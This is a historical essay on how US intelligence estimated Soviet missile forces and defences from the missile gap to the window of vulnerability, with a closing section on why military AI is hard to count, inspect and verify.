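In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their reasons. They had good coverage of more than half the territory where missile sites were most likely. There they had found three confirmed missile complexes, all still under construction, and two possible ones. This was strong evidence against a much larger force. The new complexes typically had eight launchers each,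 so 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes, and a search of half the likely territory should have found roughly a dozen.

The agencies now predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual figure, 91, fell inside that range. The Air Force dissented again and put the mid-1961 force at about 50. Khrushchev's bluff still influenced the Air Force, which dissented partly because it took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force.

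The agencies did worse with the shorter-range missiles that the Soviets aimed mainly at Europe. In 1961 the agencies expected this force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers. Two years later they had identified about 675 launch positions, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), and they admitted difficulty understanding why the Soviets wanted so many.

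### Why the American build-up went on

Robert McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961 and made the missile gap his first priority. In an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that it took him three or four weeks to find that the gap favoured the United States. By his account, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads, few of them on missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 300. He told reporters this in a session he believed was off the record. The next day the Republicans, perhaps joking, asked for the election to be rerun.

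McNamara said that the Air Force had made an honest mistake and that the CIA had been right. He gave the CIA too much credit, because the forecast Dulles had chosen in August 1960 was more than four times too high.

The build-up continued after the missile gap ended. On 5 December 1962, more than a year after the agencies had corrected their figures, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it". He told the president that there were many uncertainties in the estimates and that the country could not risk having too few weapons. Michael Krepon, a specialist in arms control, quotes the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara's advice was a hedge that did not require him to believe the Soviets were ahead.

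By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara listed these forces in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco (1967) and explained how he had decided how many weapons were enough. He said security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. The worst case was a Soviet first strike with everything they had, after which the United States would still need enough surviving weapons to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society.

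He did not believe that the Soviets were trying to acquire the means to disarm the United States in a first strike. But he again judged by capability, and called the question of their intentions "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever they intended.

By his own figures, this produced a wide margin. He said that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, so they could lose four out of five and still deliver the 400. American planners could defend the extra weapons as insurance against a surprise attack, but Soviet planners could reasonably wonder whether the United States was preparing to launch one.

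In the same speech, McNamara said that the actions of either side, "or even realistically potential actions", necessarily trigger reactions on the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. Yet he also endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. Krepon calls the speech "deeply conflicted" and says that McNamara had been worn down in part by the armed services' demands for more nuclear weapons. Those demands are another reason the build-up continued, and they had little to do with any particular estimate of Soviet strength.

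There is less evidence about how Soviet leaders interpreted all this. McNamara told WGBH that the Soviets had believed since at least the early 1960s that the United States had a first-strike strategy. He said they were wrong, but he also said there was a plan to aim the whole American force at Soviet nuclear weapons. He said he and Kennedy found the plan unacceptable because even a few surviving Soviet warheads would kill too many Americans. His account of Soviet beliefs is second-hand, and it cannot show that those beliefs caused the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s.

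### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

That build-up was very large. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964–65 and 720 launchers by October 1967. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, took these figures as evidence against a belief that had become common since the missile gap. According to this belief, American planners always overestimate Soviet forces, buy weapons against something worse still, and learn of their error only when it is too late to cancel the purchase. In 1974 Wohlstetter tested the first step in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*

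He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He left out short-term forecasts, which mostly covered launchers already under construction. He preferred these reports to intelligence estimates because defense secretaries used them to justify what they wanted to buy. He also had McNamara's assurance that the high end of each forecast was above the highest intelligence figure. He could check 51 forecasts.

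| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Actual number above the middle of the forecast | Actual number above the high end | Middle of the forecast as a share of the actual number, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 14 | 12 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 13 | 12 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 11 | 9 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 49 | 42 | |

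The errors look larger still if one leaves out the missiles that the Soviets already had or were building at the time of the forecast. The Soviets then added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle of the forecasts implied. The secret estimates were also too low. In October 1963 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental launchers by mid-1969, according to the State Department's published text, and the Soviets passed the top of that range almost two years early.

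Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. Many Americans also believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and assumed that the Soviets agreed. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as America's. Forecasters who had assumed in 1960 that Moscow wanted the force American planners feared were assuming a few years later that it wanted the one American theorists recommended.

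The 51 forecasts are not independent, because they cover only four kinds of weapon over a decade, and a single misjudgement about Soviet aims could have made many of them wrong. They are still more than enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions.

Wohlstetter also denied that a high estimate must lead to a large purchase. A rival's build-up can make a reply look hopeless, which is why McNamara refused to build a heavy missile defence of American cities. Low estimates can also lead to large purchases. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defences against bombers, partly because early studies had assumed that Soviet intercontinental missiles would not arrive until the late 1960s. Wohlstetter argued that the action-reaction phenomenon is a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" covers doing more, doing less and doing nothing.

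Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, examined spending. In 1974 prices, the US budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961, but had fallen to $6.77 billion by 1974. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had also fallen, from a peak two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter thought the two countries were competing, but that it was a stretch to call this a race when they were moving in different directions.

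His figures rule out the endless rise that Richardson's equations allow, but they are weaker evidence on whether the missile gap led the United States to buy too much. The peak years include those of the scare, and much of the later saving came from retiring old systems, including nearly 1,500 medium bombers. A country also spends less after it finishes a big purchase, whether or not it needed what it bought.

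### The replies to Wohlstetter

The journal *Foreign Policy* printed three replies with Wohlstetter's second article. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that no serious analyst believed Americans always overestimated Soviet forces. In their view, Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could make a major technical advance, then too quick to assume they could easily mass-produce the result, and finally surprised at how long production went on. The missile gap and Wohlstetter's data both fit this pattern.

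Halperin and Stone also objected that he had counted only missiles and bombers. US officials had overestimated how soon Soviet missiles would become more accurate and carry several warheads each. They had also overestimated China. In 1967 McNamara argued that work on a limited missile defence had to start at once to be ready for a Chinese missile force, which he thought might appear from the mid-1970s. By 1974 the Pentagon was predicting only 20 to 30 Chinese intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, added that the Americans had greatly overestimated Soviet missile defences and responded with multiple warheads.

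Halperin and Stone also argued that officials can make a small threat look large by choosing which parts of a secret estimate to publish, even when the estimate itself is modest. The Air Force figures that reached Congress before the 1960 election are a fair example.

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had coined the phrase "missile gap", did not think overestimates of Soviet missiles mattered. He recalled that in the late 1950s the American strategic force presented only about 50 targets, and that intelligence officers expected the Soviets to have about 150 missiles by 1961. In October 1960, by his count, 30% of those officers still feared a gap. Alsop concluded that President Eisenhower had taken a 30% chance of national destruction to save money. He wrote that people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and that a country should insure itself too.

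His argument is the strongest case for worst-case planning in this episode, but his number is wrong. He treats the share of officers who were worried, 30%, as the probability that the missiles existed, and even existing missiles would have destroyed nobody unless Moscow had decided to use them. Even a 1% chance might have justified protecting the bombers, for instance by spreading them over more bases, which would have threatened nobody. Doubling the number of weapons is harder to justify on the same grounds, because a rival may respond by building more of its own.

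Whether the Soviets were responding to American weapons remained in dispute. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, also wrote a rebuttal to Wohlstetter and argued that unnecessary American weapons would only bring a comparable Soviet response. According to Krepon, Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down.

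American planners tended to overestimate Soviet forces when a weapon was new and they could not see it, as with the first Soviet intercontinental missiles. Once satellites let them count a familiar weapon, they more often underestimated how many the Soviets would add. Worst-case planning can still lead to buying too much when the forecast is too low, for example if a defense secretary doubles the requirement. Wohlstetter did not test for this, because he compared American forecasts with Soviet forces and did not ask how much the United States bought for each missile it expected to face.

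## Soviet air defences and American multiple-warhead missiles

By 1964 American satellites could find and count Soviet missile sites, but the photographs did not always show what the missiles were for. In July of that year a satellite photographed new construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. The Soviets were building an anti-aircraft system there, but many American officials feared that it could also stop ballistic missiles. They cited this fear as a reason to put several warheads on each American missile. The Soviet Union later put several warheads on its own missiles, and by the late 1970s many Americans believed that these could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

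### Why many warheads defeat a few interceptors

A missile defence tracks an incoming warhead by radar and fires an interceptor to destroy it. The attacker can jam the radar or confuse it with decoys and chaff (clouds of metal strips), but cannot be certain before a war that this will work. The only sure method is to send more warheads than the defender has interceptors. *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel's history of the Tallinn system, gives the example of 100 interceptors around Moscow facing 150 American warheads, at least 50 of which would get through.

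With one warhead on each missile, that attack takes 150 missiles. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, make it much cheaper because one missile carries several warheads, which separate in flight and head for their own targets. The land-based Minuteman III carried three warheads and the submarine-launched Poseidon about ten. The Soviets would have needed about ten more interceptors to counter each extra Poseidon.

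MIRVs could also save money, and many officers disliked them for that reason. A country that needed 200 warheads could put them on 20 missiles instead of 200, but an enemy could destroy 20 missiles much more easily. If American warheads had to exhaust hundreds of Soviet interceptors, however, the United States had a reason to keep all 200 missiles and put 2,000 warheads on them.

### Tallinn and the Galosh

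The Americans had known since 1960 that the Soviets were working on missile defence, because a U-2 spy plane had photographed two large radars at a test range beside Lake Balkhash. The satellite film of July 1964 showed that the Soviets were building launch sites near Tallinn, and near Cherepovets in northern Russia, to a plan that analysts had never seen before. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each, but it had no missiles or electronics yet. Analysts labelled the sites as defences against missiles, aircraft, or both.

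On 7 November the Soviets showed a large new missile at their annual parade in Moscow, and the announcer said it could intercept ballistic missiles at great distances. The Americans, who named it Galosh, accepted that it was a missile-defence interceptor but did not know whether it was meant for the Tallinn system.

In the same month, the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and for the navy's next missile. The intelligence agencies did not issue their annual estimate of Soviet defences until December. They saw "persuasive reasons" to connect the Tallinn sites with missile defence. The sites had no obvious target nearby and lay under the routes that American missiles and bombers would take to the western Soviet Union. But the agencies thought it was too early to make any judgement.

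In February 1966 CIA analysts found a picture of what seemed to be the Tallinn missile, with a cluster of booster rockets and no wings. Such a missile would be very fast but unable to manoeuvre in the air, so it looked like a weapon against ballistic missiles. In 1967 the CIA concluded that a shadow had hidden the wings. It also noted that the radars resembled older anti-aircraft radars, and that nobody had found storage for nuclear warheads at the sites. Most analysts thought that an anti-missile interceptor needed a nuclear warhead, because it could not hit its target accurately enough for ordinary explosives to destroy it.

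Several military agencies remained unconvinced, and the 1967 estimate included pages of dissenting footnotes. In an internal memo, a CIA officer linked each agency's view to its interests.

| Agency | View of the Tallinn system in 1967 | Its interest, according to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably could not stop missiles, but nobody could rule it out | It served both the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted an American missile defence, and McNamara, who did not |
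| Army | Could stop missiles at sites with the right radar support | It would run any American missile defence |
| Air Force | Could defend wide areas against missiles, even without the large radars | It had to get its missiles through, and stood to gain the Minuteman III |
| Navy | Negligible ability to stop missiles | The system did not cover the areas from which its submarines would fire |

In the memo, the Air Force's main opponent in the dispute conceded that the Air Force had an honest reason to worry, because its job was to make sure its warheads reached their targets.

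General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a Senate subcommittee that he found it "difficult to accept" that the Tallinn system was only for air defence, and he urged further work on MIRVs. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told Congress that the United States had to hedge against more Galosh interceptors. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster added that he still worried that the Soviets might convert the Tallinn system into a missile defence.

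Tallinn was the greater worry because it was much larger. The Soviets planned 128 Galosh interceptors around Moscow but built only 64. They eventually deployed the Tallinn system at more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, for a total of at least 1,800. The United States had settled on a force of 1,710 long-range missiles, on land and in submarines. If the Tallinn missile had been even moderately good at stopping warheads, one warhead on each American missile might not have been enough.

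In 1968 the Army and Air Force argued that the Soviets were unlikely to spend so much on air defence when missiles had become a bigger threat than aircraft. As in the missile gap, the two services were inferring Soviet intentions from what Americans thought sensible. Manteuffel offers a simpler explanation: the Soviets had begun the programme about a decade earlier, when the United States was developing a fast, high-flying bomber, the B-70. The Americans had long since cancelled the B-70, but the Soviets may have kept deploying the system designed to shoot it down.

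By 1971 no agency disputed that Tallinn was an anti-aircraft system. It was the S-200, which could not intercept ballistic missiles. The Soviets later exported it to Libya, Syria, North Korea and other countries.

### More warheads than the threat required

The United States tested its first MIRVed missiles in August 1968, before most of the doubts about Tallinn were resolved. It deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. The Minuteman III alone cost about $12 billion, while the yearly defence budget had recently been $51 billion.

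In May 1969 a committee studying how much intelligence the United States needed on Soviet missile defences circulated a top-secret paper by Colonel A. Wood, who worked for the defense secretary. Wood argued in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969) that the country needed fairly little, because it had already planned for a much larger Soviet defence than anyone then expected. He took the intelligence agencies' high forecast for 1976 and assumed that the Soviets had struck first with their entire force. Almost 2,900 reliable American warheads would still reach the Soviet defences, which would have about 650 reliable long-range interceptors. If each interceptor stopped one warhead, about 2,250 warheads would get past them.

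This left the United States so far ahead that the quality of the Soviet defences hardly mattered. Wood calculated that if the defences failed completely, Soviet deaths would rise by only about 1%. He also found that the agencies had greatly overestimated Soviet missile defences in earlier years. His figures left out the Tallinn system, so the Americans had also expected far more true interceptors than the Soviets built.

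The agencies cut their forecasts sharply between 1966 and 1969. The Pentagon slowed some deployments in response, but Wood wrote that its planned forces had "changed only slightly". His explanation was again that one of the two possible mistakes was worse than the other. Overrating the Soviet defences would only mean buying too many weapons. But if planners assumed the defences would fail while Soviet leaders believed they worked, those leaders might not fear retaliation, and deterrence could collapse. Planners would therefore reduce their forces only if they were virtually certain that the Soviets also thought their defences useless. They could rarely get that certainty from photographs, so they could still justify the extra warheads despite most of the good news.

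Wood thought a conversion of the Tallinn system "very unlikely", but he still wanted intelligence agencies to watch for one. Watching was much cheaper than buying warheads against it.

### The targets came first

MIRVs also had an origin unrelated to Soviet defences. In 1968 Foster told the Senate that planners in 1961–62 had counted more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and that MIRVs began as a way to cover more targets with each missile. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, testified in 1969 that the programme "was not related to Galosh", because Congress had been paying for the research before anyone knew of the Galosh deployment. Milton Leitenberg relies heavily on these two statements in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision. Wohlstetter also told the Senate in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to scattered, vulnerable targets. He pointed out that a missile can exhaust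 a defence by carrying several warheads, without sending them to separate targets.

The witnesses later changed their accounts, which makes them less useful as evidence. A year after telling the Senate about the targets, Foster defended MIRVs as a hedge against Galosh and Tallinn. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs had been a "needed hedge" against the Soviet missile defence, among other things. Laird's 1969 argument also proves less than he claimed, because although American research on MIRVs came before the Galosh parade, the Americans had found the radars at the Soviet test range in 1960, before any of this planning.

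The sequence of decisions is better evidence. In November 1963 the navy had permission to plan a new missile that could reach defended cities. In the summer of 1964 an Air Force contractor proposed MIRVs for it, and that November the Pentagon ordered the navy to include them, along with better guidance. Better guidance does little to get a missile past defences, but it makes the missile much more effective against silos. The Pentagon therefore wanted to get past Soviet defences and to hit more military targets, and the new missile could do both.

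Robert McNamara also favoured MIRVs because he wanted to refuse the Joint Chiefs' requests for an American missile defence and many more missiles. MIRVs helped him show that missile defence was futile and cover more targets without adding missiles.

Many officers resisted MIRVs because they preferred a single large warhead, and the Air Force could see that MIRVs weakened its case for more Minuteman missiles. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe this resistance in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016). They write that civilian officials pressed the Air Force to accept MIRVs and won over its doubters by agreeing to fund a large warhead as well.

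Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research chief, thought the technology would have led to MIRVs whatever officials decided, because several independent programmes were developing the parts. Leitenberg disagrees, noting that early Soviet Venus probes used a roughly similar technique to release a second vehicle in orbit, yet the Soviets did not deploy a MIRVed missile until the 1970s.

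Soviet defences probably explain the timing and size of the American programme better than its existence. The Pentagon chose MIRVs within four months of the first Tallinn photographs, and the fear of a large defence gave it a reason to multiply warheads instead of saving money on missiles. Without Tallinn, the Pentagon would still have had its targets to cover, and these might well have led it to MIRVs, perhaps later and in smaller numbers. The programme also continued after the fear of Tallinn and the prospect of a large Soviet missile defence had passed, which supports this view.

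### What the 1972 treaty halted

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of its missiles, and it restricted research and development. An amendment in 1974 cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept their interceptors around Moscow. The Americans finished a site in North Dakota, ran it from October 1975 to February 1976, and closed it when Congress stopped funding it.

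The treaty stopped both countries from building the nationwide defences that MIRVs were supposed to defeat, but it did not limit warheads. A companion agreement restricted the number of missile launchers but not MIRVs. Green and Long describe the lack of a limit on MIRVs as compensation to the Americans for the larger number of Soviet launchers. Both countries continued to add warheads and make them more accurate, and each eventually had more than 10,000.

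Negotiators had discussed a ban on MIRVs, but each government proposed terms that suited it. The Americans, who had tested their MIRVs, offered to ban deployment but wanted to keep producing and stockpiling them. The Soviets, who had not caught up, offered to ban production and deployment but wanted to keep testing. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, called the result "an ingenious and disingenuous MIRV mismatch".

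The Nixon administration had by then found another use for MIRVs. The Soviets were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw MIRVs as the American counterweight. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), also by Krepon, argues that this competition and the wish to target Soviet forces were the main reasons for MIRVs. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. Krepon does not believe him and says everyone involved knew what would follow.

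Defense Secretary James Schlesinger testified the same year that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defence. He said that research on MIRVs was a precaution in case the Soviets broke the treaty. But MIRVed missiles had already been in service for four years, so his statement did not describe the deployed weapons or their targets.

In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) use the treaty as evidence against the action-and-reaction account. They object mainly to the idea that American weapons drive the arms race and that other countries would hold back if the United States did. American officials gave up a nationwide missile defence partly because they expected the Soviets to answer it with more missiles. Kissinger told the Senate that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep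 deploying offensive weapons. Instead, the Soviet build-up accelerated. William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, concluded from a Soviet official's comments that the treaty had allowed the Soviets considerably more offensive weapons than they would otherwise have had. One explanation is that the treaty freed money the Soviets would have spent on defences.

This is good evidence against the belief that one country's restraint will always lead its rival to show restraint. But it is a poor test of that belief, because the United States held back only on defence. From 1970 to the mid-1970s it was putting MIRVs on 550 Minuteman missiles and on the missiles in its submarines, so Soviet planners had little reason to see the treaty as a sign that the Americans were slowing down.

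Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other, and they argue that American moves often answered earlier Soviet ones. The American reaction to the Tallinn system fits this description. But if the Soviets built the system against the B-70, they were themselves responding to an American move, so which country seems to have started the sequence depends on how far back one looks.

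### The window of vulnerability

MIRVs made a surprise attack on missile silos look more practical. An attacker needs about two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a missile in a hardened silo. With one warhead on each missile, it uses two missiles for every one it destroys, and so disarms itself faster than its enemy. A missile with ten warheads can destroy five enemy missiles.

In the late 1970s, American analysts often claimed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the United States' 1,054 land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American missile.

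The Soviets had deployed their first MIRVed missile in 1974. By 1978–79 they had almost 500 land-based MIRVed missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on American land-based missiles. Worried Americans granted that their submarines and bombers would survive an attack. But these could not destroy Soviet silos quickly, and if the president attacked Soviet cities instead, the Soviets could use their remaining missiles to destroy American cities. He might therefore do nothing. They expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, a period that became known as the "window of vulnerability".

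In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B pressed the American intelligence agencies to judge Soviet aims as more hostile and Soviet missiles as more accurate. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the arms industry.

| | American estimate | Podvig's figure |
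|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target within which half the warheads of the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
| Blast pressure that the strongest Soviet silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 |
| Soviet land-based missiles that would survive an American first strike in the late 1970s | about 650 | about 300 |
| Soviet land-based warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 (forecast) | 6,200–6,500 (Soviet plan) |

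Accuracy matters most against a silo, and Podvig calculates that it took the Soviets until 1991 to gain the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier. His accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, shorter than the flight to the United States, so missiles fired at American silos would probably have missed by more. The window of vulnerability did not exist. Even if the missiles had been as accurate as the Americans feared, the surviving American submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value.

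Podvig also doubts that the Soviets were preparing to strike first. They spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and equipment that could still launch after a nuclear attack, all of which help a country to retaliate. They developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but did not deploy it on these missiles. Though he does not call the build-up benign, he finds that it came mostly from the inertia of the arms industry, and that the Soviets built three MIRVed missiles at once largely to satisfy rival design bureaus.

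The Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, in the volume that Krepon and colleagues edited, give more weight to American influence, arguing that the Soviets built MIRVs above all to match the United States, which had built them first. The two accounts are compatible. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, found that the Soviets responded to American technical advances, but that their industry's need for steady production determined how many weapons they built. American MIRVs probably explain why the Soviets wanted MIRVs better than they explain how many the Soviets built.

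Fear of the window of vulnerability helped to win support for new American weapons, including the MX, a land-based missile with ten accurate warheads, and the submarine-launched Trident II. The MX was supposed to be harder to destroy than Minuteman, and planners considered moving each missile among 23 shelters so that the Soviets could not find it. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, even though the supposed vulnerability of those silos had been the reason for building it. The United States deployed only 50 of the missiles, all in those silos. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that it had planned to deploy 200, and the reduction does not suggest a country racing to match its rival.

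## Why military AI is hard to count and to inspect

American satellites could photograph the Soviet launch sites near Tallinn, but the photographs could not show what the missiles could do. Military AI makes this problem much more common because more of a weapon's value lies in its software, which satellites cannot photograph.

Satellites and trade officials can track factories, airframes, data centres and shipments of advanced chips, and governments show off new weapons at parades and exercises. But rivals mostly cannot see how good the software is, how much a weapon does without a person, or how the weapon would perform in combat. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that states can check each other's warships and nuclear missiles by looking at them, but cannot check software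 this way.

### One drone, with a pilot or without

A combat drone that a pilot on the ground flies by radio can be physically identical to one whose software finds and attacks targets by itself, but only the second is an autonomous weapon. An inspector who walks around both will find the same wings, engine, cameras, computer and bombs. The piloted drone needs a radio link, but the autonomous one would probably have one too, so that its owner could call it back.

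Outsiders struggle to tell military software from civilian software, and a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Outsiders also learn little from seeing a person at the controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, replying to the same essay, wrote that in many systems nominally under human control, the person has little real chance to intervene.

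Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because they carried different arrangements of warheads. AI has no such signature, so an inspector would have to examine the software itself, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and its logs. The owner has a good reason to refuse, since anyone who learns how a weapon recognises targets may also learn how to fool it. Even with full access, the methods for working out what a model does internally are too immature to give proof that experts would generally accept.

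Even if a drone's owner agrees to an inspection, and the inspector confirms that the drone always waits for a person's permission before it fires, the owner can load different software onto the whole fleet the next day. Building extra missile silos took years of digging in view of satellites, but satellites cannot see a software update. Unless the hardware can block or record changes, the inspection proves little about how the drones will behave a week later. Fujimoto and Benz want research on tamper-resistant safeguards, though nobody has shown that these would work on a weapon whose owner wants to defeat them.

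Suppose a country has 200 of these drones and 50 pilots, each of whom can fly one drone at a time. It can attack with 50 drones at once if they need pilots, or with all 200 if software can fly them. A rival that has counted every drone and pilot correctly would still face a worst case four times as large as the piloted attack, and better satellites would not narrow that gap.

### Why the worst case is so far from the likely one

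Much of the technology behind military AI is civilian, and Scharre compared it to computers. Companies drive AI development, researchers publish their work openly, and anyone can download many trained models. A rival's likely strength depends on what its armed forces have adopted and learned to use, while a worst-case estimate includes whatever its whole technology industry could supply. British planners in 1909 faced a similar gap between likely and worst-case strength, but they knew which shipyards to watch.

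Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, but after decades of negotiation it still has no formal verification system. They attribute this to the large number of public and private organisations involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and equipment and knowledge that serve both medicine and war.

An open market at least shows roughly what a country's companies can do. Meserole warned that if the United States and China both imposed strict export controls, they would lose this information and become less certain of each other's abilities. Export controls may therefore slow a rival's progress but also make the rival harder to judge.

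The same system can also serve both attack and defence, so software often fails Jervis's test of whether observers can tell the two apart. A program that searches networks for weaknesses helps a defender repair them and an attacker break in. Even a system used only for defence can look aggressive while it works. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gives the example of a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. Another country may mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened.

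The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is more hopeful, arguing that advanced AI could eventually help countries build defences that others can confirm are only defensive. But it predicts that these defences will come last, after secure software, better verification methods and a huge increase in industrial capacity, so they offer little help to a planner who must decide now.

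Software can also change many times between the order for an aircraft and its entry into service. A fighter ordered in 2026 may enter service in the late 2030s and face software that nobody has yet written. Meserole argued that algorithms, data and computing power had improved steadily enough to allow decent forecasts for the near future but not for the distant one. A planner looking ten or fifteen years ahead has to allow for a breakthrough without knowing what it would be.

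Such fears can be premature. *Don't Bet the Future* lists driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons among the technologies that took longer than expected. A country that can write software quickly should also take some comfort from how fast software changes, as Britain once did from its fast shipyards. Its defence ministry could buy aircraft and decide later how much autonomy to give them. A rival, however, would see the aircraft but have to guess how autonomous they were.

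Finally, armed forces are often unsure how well their own AI systems work. Scharre contrasted them with the driverless-car company Waymo, which by 2019 had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armed forces have little data from real wars, and in peacetime they cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to confuse their machines. A system may do well in every exercise and then fail because the battlefield differs slightly from the training range. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but armed forces still have little evidence of how their systems would perform in a future war.

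Even a perfect spy might not learn how well a rival's military AI works. Oleg Penkovsky could expose the missile gap as a myth because people in Moscow knew how few missiles they had, but a spy inside a drone programme might report only that its engineers are unsure whether the system will work. Cautious planners will then assume that the rival's system works and that their own may fail. If both countries do this, each will believe it is behind, even if the two systems are almost identical.

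### The argument from speed

People who favour removing human approval often argue that a country that waits for a person to approve fire will be too slow and lose to a rival whose machines fire without approval, so it must remove the person too. Chinese writers have imagined a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow, and some Americans call the same prospect "hyperwar". Fujimoto and Benz describe how this argument could persuade commanders who don't want to give up control. Machines are faster and may be cheaper, so refusing to use them can seem irresponsible.

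The argument is strong when seconds decide the outcome and the target is obvious. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second, so the ship has 20 seconds to stop it. If the ship's interceptor needs 12 seconds to launch and reach the missile, 8 remain for the decision, and an officer who needs 10 is too late. Speed also helps when one person has to coordinate many units at once. Scharre noted that software beat expert players at the computer game Dota 2 with exactly the same units, because it took in information and coordinated its moves faster.

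But the ship has 20 seconds to respond whether a person or a computer launched the missile, so the case for automating its defence does not depend on whether the rival requires human approval. Matching the rival matters more in a rapid exchange, such as a fight between drone swarms, where each side reacts to the other's last move. It matters very little in an attack on a bridge, because the bridge cannot move during a ten-second delay.

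Speed also multiplies mistakes. In May 2010 trading algorithms helped cut the value of the US stock market by almost 10% within minutes. Two years later a faulty algorithm at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $460 million, more than the firm's entire assets, in 45 minutes. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. These tripped more than 1,200 times on a single day in 2015. Scharre pointed out that war has no regulator to halt it, so armed forces would have to build limits into their own systems.

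False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that two rival forces meet 100 times a day and that software mistakes one in 10,000 harmless encounters for an attack. In peacetime, this produces between three and four false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in 20 years, there will be about 73 false alarms for each real attack. If the countries are at war and half of the encounters are real attacks, the same software will raise one false alarm for every 10,000 attacks it correctly detects. Automatic fire may therefore be sensible for a ship in wartime but reckless on a peacetime patrol.

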